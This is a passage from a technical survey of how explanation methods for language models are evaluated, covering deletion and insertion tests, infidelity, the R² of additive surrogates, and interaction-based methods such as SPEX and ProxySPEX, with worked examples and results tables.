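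Tests that ask questions about a supplied document come closer to having a known answer. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to trace single words of a response, such as names and years, back to the context, and reports accuracy gains of 11 to 23 per cent over earlier methods on four benchmarks. Such benchmarks can establish which passage supports an answer, but not by themselves that the model took the answer from there, since it may have known it from training. One remedy, suggested by the random labels of Zhou and colleagues, is to put invented facts in the document that no model could have seen before. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six language models, but its tests, such as deleting the highest-scored tokens, have no known answer.

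### From planted signals to natural ones

A planted marker is unusually easy for an explanation method to find because it is a new word with no other meaning, it settles the label alone or with one partner, and nothing else in the text can replace it. The evidence in a real review is weaker and more spread out. Twenty mildly favourable words may each raise the output a little, and several may be redundant, so that deleting any one of them changes nothing. A method that ranks a decisive marker first could still divide the credit badly among those twenty words, and a precision score for one or two words would not detect this. Of the four designs, only the word-weight experiment specifies how large each score should be, and the transformers did not learn its rule.

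Tests with planted words also favour explanations made of word scores. Bastings and colleagues chose lexical shortcuts partly because they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. If a model relies on the overlap between two sentences or the position of a phrase, every score may be correct and the reader may still not discover the rule.

A method that does well in one case may also do poorly in another. The ranking of methods changed between BERT and the LSTM, and a method that found all the single markers could miss many of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that before developers explain their own model, they train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. This test can expose an unsuitable method with little effort, but developers have to guess what kind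 of shortcut to plant, and they often don't anticipate the shortcuts that matter most in practice.

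## Tests that delete or insert the highest-scored words

When a text contains no planted marker, nobody knows in advance which words the model relies on, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing the text. They remove the highest-scored words and measure how far the prediction falls, or keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. These tests work for any model and any text, which partly explains why they are so common. But most of them use only the order of the scores, not their size.

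### How the tests work

The two best-known measures took their present form in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues. Let f(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for text x, and let R be the set of highest-scored words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that deleting its highest-scored words greatly weakens the prediction. Despite the name, it also has low sufficiency, meaning that those words alone preserve the prediction.

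The test requires choosing how many words go into R. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted in the dataset, or repeated the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They called the averaged version the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

A deletion curve plots the model's output as the tester removes words one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. A smaller area under this curve indicates a better explanation. An insertion curve plots the output as the tester adds words to an empty text in the same order, and here a larger area is better.

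Suppose a model gives the review "wonderful but slow" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an explanation scores "wonderful" 0.5, "but" 0 and "slow" −0.15. The table gives invented outputs for each step.

| Words removed or inserted so far | Output as words are removed | Output as words are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "wonderful" | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "wonderful", "but" | 0.20 | 0.95 |
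| all three | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When R contains one word, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, which is negative because the model scores "wonderful" alone as more positive than the whole review. If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area is 0.38 under the deletion curve and 0.85 under the insertion curve.

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve contain much the same information, as do sufficiency and the insertion curve. Their published values may still not be comparable, because DeYoung and colleagues stopped after removing half of the words, while Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, averaged over every step until no words were left.

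Doubling all three scores in the example would change none of these results, because the tests would still delete and insert the words in the same order. The same is true of any other change to the scores that preserves their order.

### Infidelity

A measure that does use the size of the scores is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Their definition allows many kinds of change to the input. For removed words it becomes

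infidelity = average over removed sets D of [ Σ over i in D of φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x without D)) ]²

The sum is the fall in the output that the scores predict, and the second part is the actual fall. In the example, suppose removing only "but" leaves the output at 0.80 and removing only "slow" raises it to 0.95. The original scores then have an infidelity of 0 over the three single deletions, while the doubled scores have an infidelity of about 0.09. R² over random masks, the usual measure of fit for surrogates of language models, also uses squared errors of this kind.

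Edin and colleagues suspect that such tests fail when words interact. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so each word's score should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should sum to 1. No pair of scores can meet both requirements. If the three possible removals count equally, the best choice is 1/3 for each word, which gives an infidelity of 0.11.

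Edin and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the tests. For an additive surrogate, however, it's the correct result, because the surrogate represents the prediction as a sum of the words' effects, and the effects in this model aren't additive.

### Results for LIME and SHAP

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with gradients, attention weights and random scores. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency on all five datasets where they used BERT with an LSTM on top. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores.

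The results were weaker for the two datasets where an LSTM replaced BERT because the documents were too long. On articles about clinical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.006, and gradients did better at 0.046.

On a set of commonsense questions, LIME's comprehensiveness was three times that of random scores, but its scores matched the words people had highlighted slightly less well than random scores did. Jacovi and Goldberg called for this distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

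Leemann and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests of SHAP and other methods on BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Their main results table must show the insertion results, although its caption reads "deletion". The accompanying text describes insertion, for which low values are good, and an appendix refers to the same table as the insertion results and gives the deletion results separately. If the figures came from deletion, the plain gradient would be the best method and SHAP among the worst, which would contradict their conclusions.

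The table below gives both sets of results, averaged over the three models. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, without altering the text.

| Method | IMDB, insertion (low is good) | IMDB, deletion (high is good) | Yelp, insertion (low is good) | Yelp, deletion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
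| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Gradient | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.271 |

LIME's poor average on the IMDB film reviews comes almost entirely from GPT-2, where its deletion score was 0.479, compared with 0.859 for SHAP. On BERT, LIME scored 0.875 and SHAP 0.881. LIME's word scores for GPT-2 were probably bad, because they also did poorly when Leemann and colleagues compared each method's scores with the word weights of a simple classifier based on word counts. The rank correlation for GPT-2 was 0.21 for LIME and 0.56 for SHAP. For the other two models, LIME had the higher correlation.

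Leemann and colleagues argue against additive explanations of transformers, but they note that these tests, on which SHAP does so well, use only the ranking of the words. In the earlier calculation for a single attention layer, additive scores got the direction of every change right and only the size wrong, an error that would hardly affect the result of a deletion test. When Leemann and colleagues tested predictions of the size of the change, their own surrogate had a clear advantage.

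*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) is a more recent audit by a single independent researcher. It covers small decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. The main test of explanations used the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and 100 inputs, which were either e-SNLI sentence pairs or synthetic emergency department notes.

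Delaunay compared LIME and two versions of Kernel SHAP with random scores and leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the output falls when only that word is deleted. One version fitted the probabilities and the other the log-odds. These are the results for the three-way question on e-SNLI, with words deleted.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Area under deletion curve | Area under insertion curve |
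|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| Kernel SHAP, probability | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| Kernel SHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

All the methods are far better than random. The surrogates beat leave-one-out when the test removes the top words, but leave-one-out has the best insertion curve and better sufficiency than LIME and the log-odds version. Delaunay's claim that the surrogates consistently achieve lower sufficiency holds for the emergency notes but not for e-SNLI.

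### Broken text and the choice of removal rule

Removing half the words of a review leaves a string unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's predicted score may then fall because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing words mattered. Edin and colleagues list this among the main criticisms of such tests, citing *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021).

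Removing the same number of words at random provides a partial check. In Delaunay's e-SNLI test, this lowered the probability by 0.195 on average, while removing the top words lowered it by up to 0.664. General confusion from missing words can't explain most of that larger drop. But the top words might also be the ones whose removal garbles a sentence most, such as its main verb, and random removal can't rule this out.

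As a more thorough remedy, Hase and colleagues proposed showing the model masked texts during training so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. Only people who can train the model can use this method, and the explanation then describes the newly trained model rather than the original.

DeYoung and colleagues deliberately kept the existing model, whereas Hooker and colleagues (2019) used a test called ROAR, which removes the top-scored features from the training data and trains a new model for each fraction removed. This avoids testing a model on unfamiliar input. However, the new model may learn to use words that the original model ignored, so the result reflects the information in the data more than the behavior of the original model.

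Which method scores higher can also depend on how words are removed. On the three-way question about emergency notes, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than Kernel SHAP (0.464 vs. 0.453) when Delaunay deleted words, but lower (0.406 vs. 0.426) when he replaced them with the string "[MASK]". Gaps this small on so few inputs may be due to chance, but many published rankings of methods depend on gaps of similar size.

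The mask string also made the test worse at distinguishing top-scored words from random ones. On the three-way e-SNLI question, random removal lowered the probability by 0.297 instead of 0.195, while removing the top words by log-odds Kernel SHAP lowered it by 0.598 instead of 0.664, so the gap between the two shrank by about a third. Delaunay attributes the mask string's effect to its absence from the underlying models' pre-training.

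Replacing words with the mask token may work better for BERT, because its pre-training included that token, although Bastings and colleagues found that LIME did better on BERT with the unknown-word token. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues had to use the end-of-text token. Reporting results under two removal rules gives readers some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of rule. If the user cares about a particular kind of removal, such as leaving a document out of a prompt, the test should use it.

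### Scores from different models

A deletion score depends on the model as well as the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both f₁ and f₂ output 1 when all features are present, and their coefficients explain them perfectly. Removing features from f₁ in order of importance lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the cumulative drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The explanation of f₂ appears more faithful only because f₂ concentrates more of its weight on one feature.

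Interactions between features can affect comprehensiveness even more. Edin and colleagues also consider an "or" model, which outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present, and an "and" model, which requires both features in each pair. The worst possible ranking of the features for the "and" model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than the 0.60 of the best possible ranking for the "or" model.

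The highest attainable score also differs between trained models. On short Yelp reviews, it was typically about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) and about 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared such scores across models, some to support claims that a new training method makes models easier to explain.

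Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the words, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few at each step. Keeping five was enough on most datasets, but the AG News articles required 1,000. When it kept five, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor.

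Normalisation often changed which models ranked as most faithfully explained. On AG News, model rankings by comprehensiveness before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25. Rankings of methods on a single model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across datasets and measures. Comparisons of LIME, SHAP and other methods within one model therefore largely hold despite this objection.

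### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

LIME and SHAP score words by removing them and measuring how the output changes, and the tests work the same way. Gradient methods score words without removing any. Critics argue that the tests may therefore measure how similar a method is to the test rather than how faithful it is.

If the test removes a single word, no method can beat leave-one-out with the same removal rule, because leave-one-out ranks words by the quantity the test measures. More generally, anyone can search directly for the word ranking that gives the best test score, as Edin and colleagues do to find the score's limits.

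The most accurate scores don't always give the best removal order. In the "and" model above, the exact Shapley values are 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄. Removing the features in that order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.85. The best order removes x₁ and then x₃, which disables both pairs in two steps and raises the average to 0.925. It ranks x₂ below x₃ because x₂ no longer matters once x₁ is gone, even though x₂ has more influence on the full input. After normalisation, the exact Shapley values score only 0.73 out of 1.

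However, a method can do well on these tests without deleting or inserting words itself. LRP alters no inputs, yet it came close to SHAP on the IMDB reviews and clearly beat LIME on average. In experiments by Edin and colleagues, the best method on the longer Yelp reviews was DecompX, which also removes no words and instead splits up the vectors inside the transformer.

The poor results for gradients are harder to interpret. In the tests with planted shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues found that the length of the gradient identified markers in BERT better than LIME did. But gradients did badly in the deletion tests of DeYoung and colleagues and of Leemann and colleagues. The models and datasets differ, and results for gradients depend heavily on the method used to condense them into one number per word. Still, the conflict is a good reason not to dismiss gradient methods based on deletion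 tests alone.

### Saturated probabilities

Probabilities near 0 and 1 change little even when the underlying evidence changes a lot. Delaunay gives the example of an emergency note with two alarming symptoms, either of which would justify immediate care. Deleting one symptom might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large change, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. A test based on probabilities would record an effect of less than 0.05.

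Measuring the fall in log-odds avoids this compression. Delaunay tested across four models whether fitting the surrogate to log-odds also helps. Kernel SHAP fitted to log-odds did better than Kernel SHAP fitted to probabilities when he measured comprehensiveness in log-odds (p = 0.0040 after correction for multiple tests), but the difference was not statistically significant when he measured it in probabilities (corrected p = 0.606).

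A surrogate fitted on one scale can be expected to do better when the test uses that scale, but the advantage was not uniform. On the smallest model, the log-odds version had higher log-odds comprehensiveness than the probability version in only two of four comparisons.

Log-odds also exaggerate changes that hardly matter in practice. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. To prevent extreme values, Delaunay treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and any above 0.9999 as 0.9999. He suggests that masked texts with probabilities near these limits explain why the log-odds version did worse on some inputs where the model was only moderately confident.

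Probabilities are the better scale for checking whether a decision would change. Log-odds are better for finding evidence that barely changes the probability because the prediction is already confident.

### Generated text

All of these tests track a single number, such as the probability of a class. A chatbot that writes a paragraph doesn't provide one, so the tester has to choose one, such as the probability of producing the original answer again. Explaining written answers also takes much longer. Delaunay estimates that a SHAP explanation with 512 masked copies takes about 1 to 3 seconds on the faster decision models, but between 4 and 41 minutes when an eight-billion-parameter model has to write out its answer each time.

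*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score for generated text that also avoids broken input. For a token t in a prompt, the score is

log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with t unknown) ]

To calculate the denominator, the method replaces the token rather than deleting it. It averages the probability of the response over all the tokens that could stand in that position, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. The average therefore mostly reflects the model's output on plausible prompts.

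Suppose the response has a probability of 0.30 with the actual token and 0.10 with the only plausible alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the two equally likely, the denominator is 0.20 and the score is 0.41. If the actual token is 99 per cent likely, the denominator is 0.298 and the score is below 0.01. A word that readers could have guessed therefore scores close to zero, even if deleting it would ruin the answer. The score measures how much information the token adds to the rest of the prompt. A deletion test measures how much the model depends on the token being present, so it could rate the score poorly even when the score is accurate.

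### What a good deletion score licenses

A few experiments let us compare deletion scores with a known answer. In one, Delaunay wrote a hidden rule into the question, telling the model to classify a routine medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words. He counted only cases where the model obeyed. The table shows the results when the note contained all three code words and any one of them was enough.

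| Method | Share of code words found | Comprehensiveness | Area under insertion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, probability | 1.00 | 0.618 | 0.929 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.444 | 0.895 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.440 | 0.866 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.132 | 0.853 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the four methods in the same order as the known answer does. The model classifies the input as urgent until every code word is deleted, so a method that misses one scores lower. The insertion curve barely separates the methods, because inserting one code word is enough to make the classification urgent.

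Comprehensiveness became the less informative measure when the note had to contain both of two code words. Removing either word reversed the classification, so a method could score well after finding only one. Testers who report both kinds of measure can catch failures they would miss with only one, but they can still overlook a badly ranked word in the middle of the list.

A good deletion score thus supports the claim that, under the chosen removal rule, the model's prediction depends more on the top-ranked words as a group than on the groups that competing methods selected. This may be the most relevant evidence available for a notice that must name the main reasons for refusing credit, provided that removing a factor from the input makes sense.

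These tests use only the ranking of the words, so a good result doesn't show that a word's score measures the size of its effect. It also doesn't show that the model ignores lower-ranked words. If "superb" and "wonderful" can each sustain a positive prediction alone, an explanation that ranks "superb" last can still have excellent sufficiency, because keeping "wonderful" preserves the prediction. When words interact strongly in a transformer, a ranking can pass every deletion test even though no set of additive scores comes close to predicting the model's outputs.

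## How much of a language model's output an additive surrogate reproduces

Researchers check the size of the scores, as well as their order, by masking many random selections of parts of the text, running the model on each masked copy, and comparing its outputs with the surrogate's predictions. This measures how close to additive the model is on that text, which can vary widely from one text to another.

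The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ [f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ [f(z) − f̄]²

where f(z) is the model's output for mask z, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction, and f̄ is the model's mean output. Both sums run over masks that keep each part with a probability of one half. R² is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if the surrogate does no better than always guessing the mean, and negative if it does worse.

### Single-part and joint terms

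The two-word classifier outputs 1 for "the good", 2 for "good" and 0 otherwise. Its best additive fit has a constant of 0.25 and scores of 1.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "the". The fit is off by 0.25 on every input, which gives an R² of 0.91.

No additive surrogate can do better on this text, and a formula called the Fourier expansion shows why. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use it to analyse language models. Let x be +1 for a word that is present and −1 for a word that is absent. The classifier's four outputs then follow from

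f = 0.75 + 0.75 x_good − 0.25 x_the − 0.25 x_good x_the

The constant is the mean output. Each of the next two terms depends on a single word, and the last, the joint term, depends on both. Any model's outputs on masked copies can be expanded this way, with one term for every possible set of parts.

The product of two different terms averages to zero over all masks, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here that sum is 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.6875. The single-word terms contribute 0.625 of it, or 91 per cent.

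An additive surrogate has no joint terms, so it cannot reproduce the variance in the model's joint terms. The best additive surrogate has the same constant and single-part coefficients as the model, which leaves no other error. Its R² therefore equals the share of the model's variance in single-part terms. Kang and colleagues derive the same result for surrogates that include joint terms up to a chosen size. The best of these has all the model's coefficients up to that size and omits the rest.

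Restoring a part changes x from −1 to +1, so the best additive score is twice the single-part coefficient. This score, called the Banzhaf value, is the average effect of restoring the part when every selection of the other parts counts equally. The Shapley value instead gives more weight to selections that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

An additive surrogate can have a high R² even when interactions are strong. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. Neither word alone changes the output, yet the best additive fit reaches an R² of 0.67, because a perturbed copy of the input that keeps one of the words is more likely to contain both. If the model outputs 1 only when three words are all present, the best R² is 0.43. If it outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present, the best R² is 0.

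R² also depends on the removal rule. With the placeholder that made the two-word classifier additive, the best R² is 1. For long texts, the choice of masks matters too. Nearly all random masks of a 1,000-word text keep between 450 and 550 words, so R² measures how well the surrogate predicts outputs for texts with about half their words missing. R² can be low even if the surrogate accurately predicts the effect of removing one or two words.

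### Why Shapley values can give a poor fit

On the two-word text, the Shapley values are also 1.5 and −0.5, but they predict the model's output with an R² of only 0.82. The whole difference comes from the constant, which SHAP fixes at 0, the model's output for the empty text, instead of 0.25.

With three or more parts, the Shapley values themselves can differ from the scores in the best fit. Kang and colleagues show that a part's Shapley value combines its single-part coefficient with a third of each three-part coefficient that involves it, a fifth of each five-part coefficient, and so on. Adding a second "the" to the example lowers the best R² to 0.85 and the R² of the Shapley values to 0.71. Nearly all of the gap between these two R² values still comes from the constant.

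In longer texts, the constant alone can push R² below 0, even if every Shapley value is exactly right. SHAP's predictions must match the model on both the full and the empty text, so over random masks they average halfway between those two outputs. Suppose the model's log-odds for a review are 4 in full and 0 when empty, but average 3 over random masks, with a variance of 0.25. SHAP's predictions average 2, so their mean squared error is at least 1 and R² cannot exceed −3.

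Kang and colleagues are not surprised that SHAP has a poor R², since Shapley values are not defined to minimise the error on random masks. The poor R² is a reason not to use Shapley values to predict outputs, but it doesn't show that they were calculated wrongly.

### Tracing a statement to sentences in its context

Additive surrogates have done well at tracing a chatbot's statements to the documents in its prompt. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random selections of sentences from the supplied context and calculates the probability that the model would still generate the original statement. It then fits an additive surrogate to the log-odds of these probabilities, and each sentence's coefficient is its score.

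ContextCite fits the scores with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of their absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly 0. Each masked copy requires another run of the language model, so it helps to use few of them. In one example, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 masked copies. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 scores from 32 outputs, because infinitely many sets of scores fit them perfectly. LASSO can find a good set if only a few sentences matter.

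Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by deleting sentences one at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. For statements by Llama-3-8B, usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts. When fitted to few masked copies, LASSO also predicted the log-odds for new copies more accurately than ordinary least squares did.

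In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so an additive surrogate works well in such a case.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. For each masked copy, they added up the scores of the remaining sentences. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the statement, and it equals 1 if the surrogate puts all the copies in the right order.

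The ContextCite paper tested Llama-3-8B on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news articles. With 32 masked copies, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including gradients and leave-one-out, and using more copies, up to 256, improved it further. On the larger Llama-3-70B, it also beat the alternatives tested on two datasets.

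The linear datamodeling score is more demanding than a deletion test because it covers random combinations of sentences as well as the highest-scored ones. But it doesn't measure the size of the errors. If the surrogate predicts log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 for three copies and the model gives 1, 1.1 and 6, the score is still perfect.

### Measuring what additive fits miss

Kang and colleagues then measured R² directly and fit surrogates with joint terms on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the parts were words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding over a passage, and the parts were the passage's words. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the parts were sentences. The output was the log-odds of a positive review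 in the first task and a measure of how likely the model was to generate its original answer in the other two.

SPEX is designed to find the important joint terms without testing them all. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large. It chooses masks in structured batches, each of which splits the terms into 256 groups and reveals each group's total. It then repeats the batch with certain words switched between present and absent. If a group contains one large term, its total changes sign when an odd number of the switched words belong to that term. The pattern of sign changes identifies the term, much as an error-correcting code identifies a message sent over a noisy line.

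The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input for some of the tested length ranges. The Banzhaf column is a direct estimate of the best additive fit.

| Task and parts | Number of parts | SHAP | LIME | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, words | 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, words | 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment, words | 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
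| DROP, words | 64–127 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

LIME comes very close to the best additive fit in almost every group, even though its weights favour nearly complete texts. Its shortfall therefore reflects a limit of all additive surrogates when removed words are replaced with an unknown-word token, as they were here. SHAP does much worse than either, and on long reviews its predictions are far less accurate than guessing the same value every time. The fixed constant may explain much of this, but sampling error in hundreds of estimated scores would also lower R², and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

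Kang and colleagues describe SPEX's advantage over LIME on long inputs as up to 20 per cent, which is a relative gain. In the longest group of inputs for each task, R² rises from 0.59 to 0.71, 0.46 to 0.55, and 0.53 to 0.63. The gain is much larger on some shorter inputs. In the longest reviews, the best additive fit leaves 41 per cent of the variance unexplained, and SPEX recovers less than a third of that. The rest lies mostly in joint terms that SPEX did not find.

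SPEX's perfect score on the shortest reviews is weak evidence that it can predict new outputs, because it was tested on outputs it had already been fitted to. It used at least 16,128 masks per input, and an 11-word text has only 2,048 possible masks. The comparison with LIME is still informative, since LIME fitted an additive surrogate to equally many outputs and could not match them.

### Scores for groups of words

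When there are few parts, researchers can score every small group using an interaction index, such as n-Shapley values. Another index, Faith-Shap, is the set of scores for all groups up to a given size that best fits the model under SHAP's weighting of the masks. Faith-Banzhaf is the same except that all masks are weighted equally.

Faith-Banzhaf shows how large the important groups are in the shortest texts.

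| Largest group with its own score | Sentiment, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| one part | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| two parts | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| three parts | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| four parts | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Adding pairwise interactions recovers three-quarters of what an additive surrogate misses in short reviews, but only about two-fifths in HotpotQA. This fits the design of HotpotQA, where an answer may depend on up to three sentences. Faith-Shap did well on the reviews, but on these HotpotQA questions its R² was −19.14 with pairs and −2.33 with triples. Adding interactions therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions if the fit gives more weight to other masks than to those used in the test.

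Additive scores can hide how words interact. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues report that additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative. The table gives invented log-odds of a positive review.

| Words kept from the pair | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 2 |
| "never" only | −2 |
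| "fails" only | −2 |
| neither | 1 |

Either word without the other makes the review negative, yet both get a score of 0.5, which suggests that each is mildly favourable. The best additive fit to these four outputs has an R² of only 0.04.

Kang and colleagues also explained why Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered an altered trolley problem correctly only 11.8 per cent of the time. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The last sentence is a warning that pulling it may cause physical strain. SHAP gave "pulling" and "lever" strongly negative scores but gave the words around them positive ones. SPEX gave many words in the sentence negative scores and found a joint effect among "you haven't yet". Removing the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though the warning should have made the right answer easier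 to find. One puzzle is weak evidence for SPEX, but the test is a good one because it checks the explanation against the model's own answers.

### The plateau

Fitting an additive surrogate to more masked copies cannot close the gap between it and the model, as the Fourier expansion implies. When Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) increased the number of copies fourfold in *ProxySPEX*, the R² of an additive LASSO fit soon levelled off, while that of a surrogate with joint terms kept improving.

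ProxySPEX, a method from Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX for an equally good fit. It relies on the fact that when a big group of input parts has a large joint term, smaller groups inside it usually do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" have a large joint term, for example, then "never" and "fails" probably have one too. Butler and colleagues took the largest terms in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task and removed one part at a time from each term's group. Over 80 per cent of the resulting smaller groups also had terms among the largest.

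Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX fits a large collection of small trees to the model's outputs on random masks, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest ones. About 200 terms matched the accuracy of the full collection. The approach works less well when a large group has a joint effect but its smaller subgroups don't, as Butler and colleagues confirmed with artificial data.

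The ProxySPEX paper tests four datasets with between 60 and 512 parts per input, including captioned photographs whose parts were image patches and words. ProxySPEX's fit was on average about 15 to 25 per cent better than the additive surrogate's. It is unclear which language model produced the HotpotQA and DROP results, since the main text names models with eight billion parameters and the appendix names one with three billion.

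Better predictions also led to better choices of what to remove. Butler and colleagues used each surrogate to find the set of parts whose removal should change the output most, then removed it. Removing the sets found with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than removing those found with the additive fit. Sets found with an additive surrogate consist of the highest-scored parts, so they don't account for parts that are redundant or matter only together.

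With few masked copies, however, joint terms can make a surrogate less accurate. Except on film reviews, the original SPEX usually did worse than the additive fit at the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, which ran to thousands of copies per input.

### Attention heads as the parts

The same methods can score components inside a transformer. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parts and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history as the output. They studied the first three, middle three and last three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 questions with each of 5,000 random sets of heads switched off. They then used an additive fit and ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions.

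ProxySPEX selected more accurate models than the additive fit did at every number of heads tested. With 111 questions, a single answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point, so small differences may be due to chance. Joint terms, especially those for heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

Some of these interactions may come from the way the experiment removed heads. Butler and colleagues set the output of each removed head to zero and scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in its layer to compensate. If 16 of the 32 heads remained, their outputs were doubled. Removing one head therefore changed the weight of all the others in its layer, much as deleting a word changes the attention shares of the remaining words. But the experiment used the same rule in every layer, so the rule alone does not explain why interactions grew stronger in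 later layers.

The study examines how a model's accuracy depends on its heads, not how a prediction depends on words. A transformer could respond additively to words even if its heads interact, and the reverse is also possible. The joint terms in the text experiments also don't show whether attention caused them, because the feed-forward networks can produce interactions too.

### A surrogate for thousands of essays

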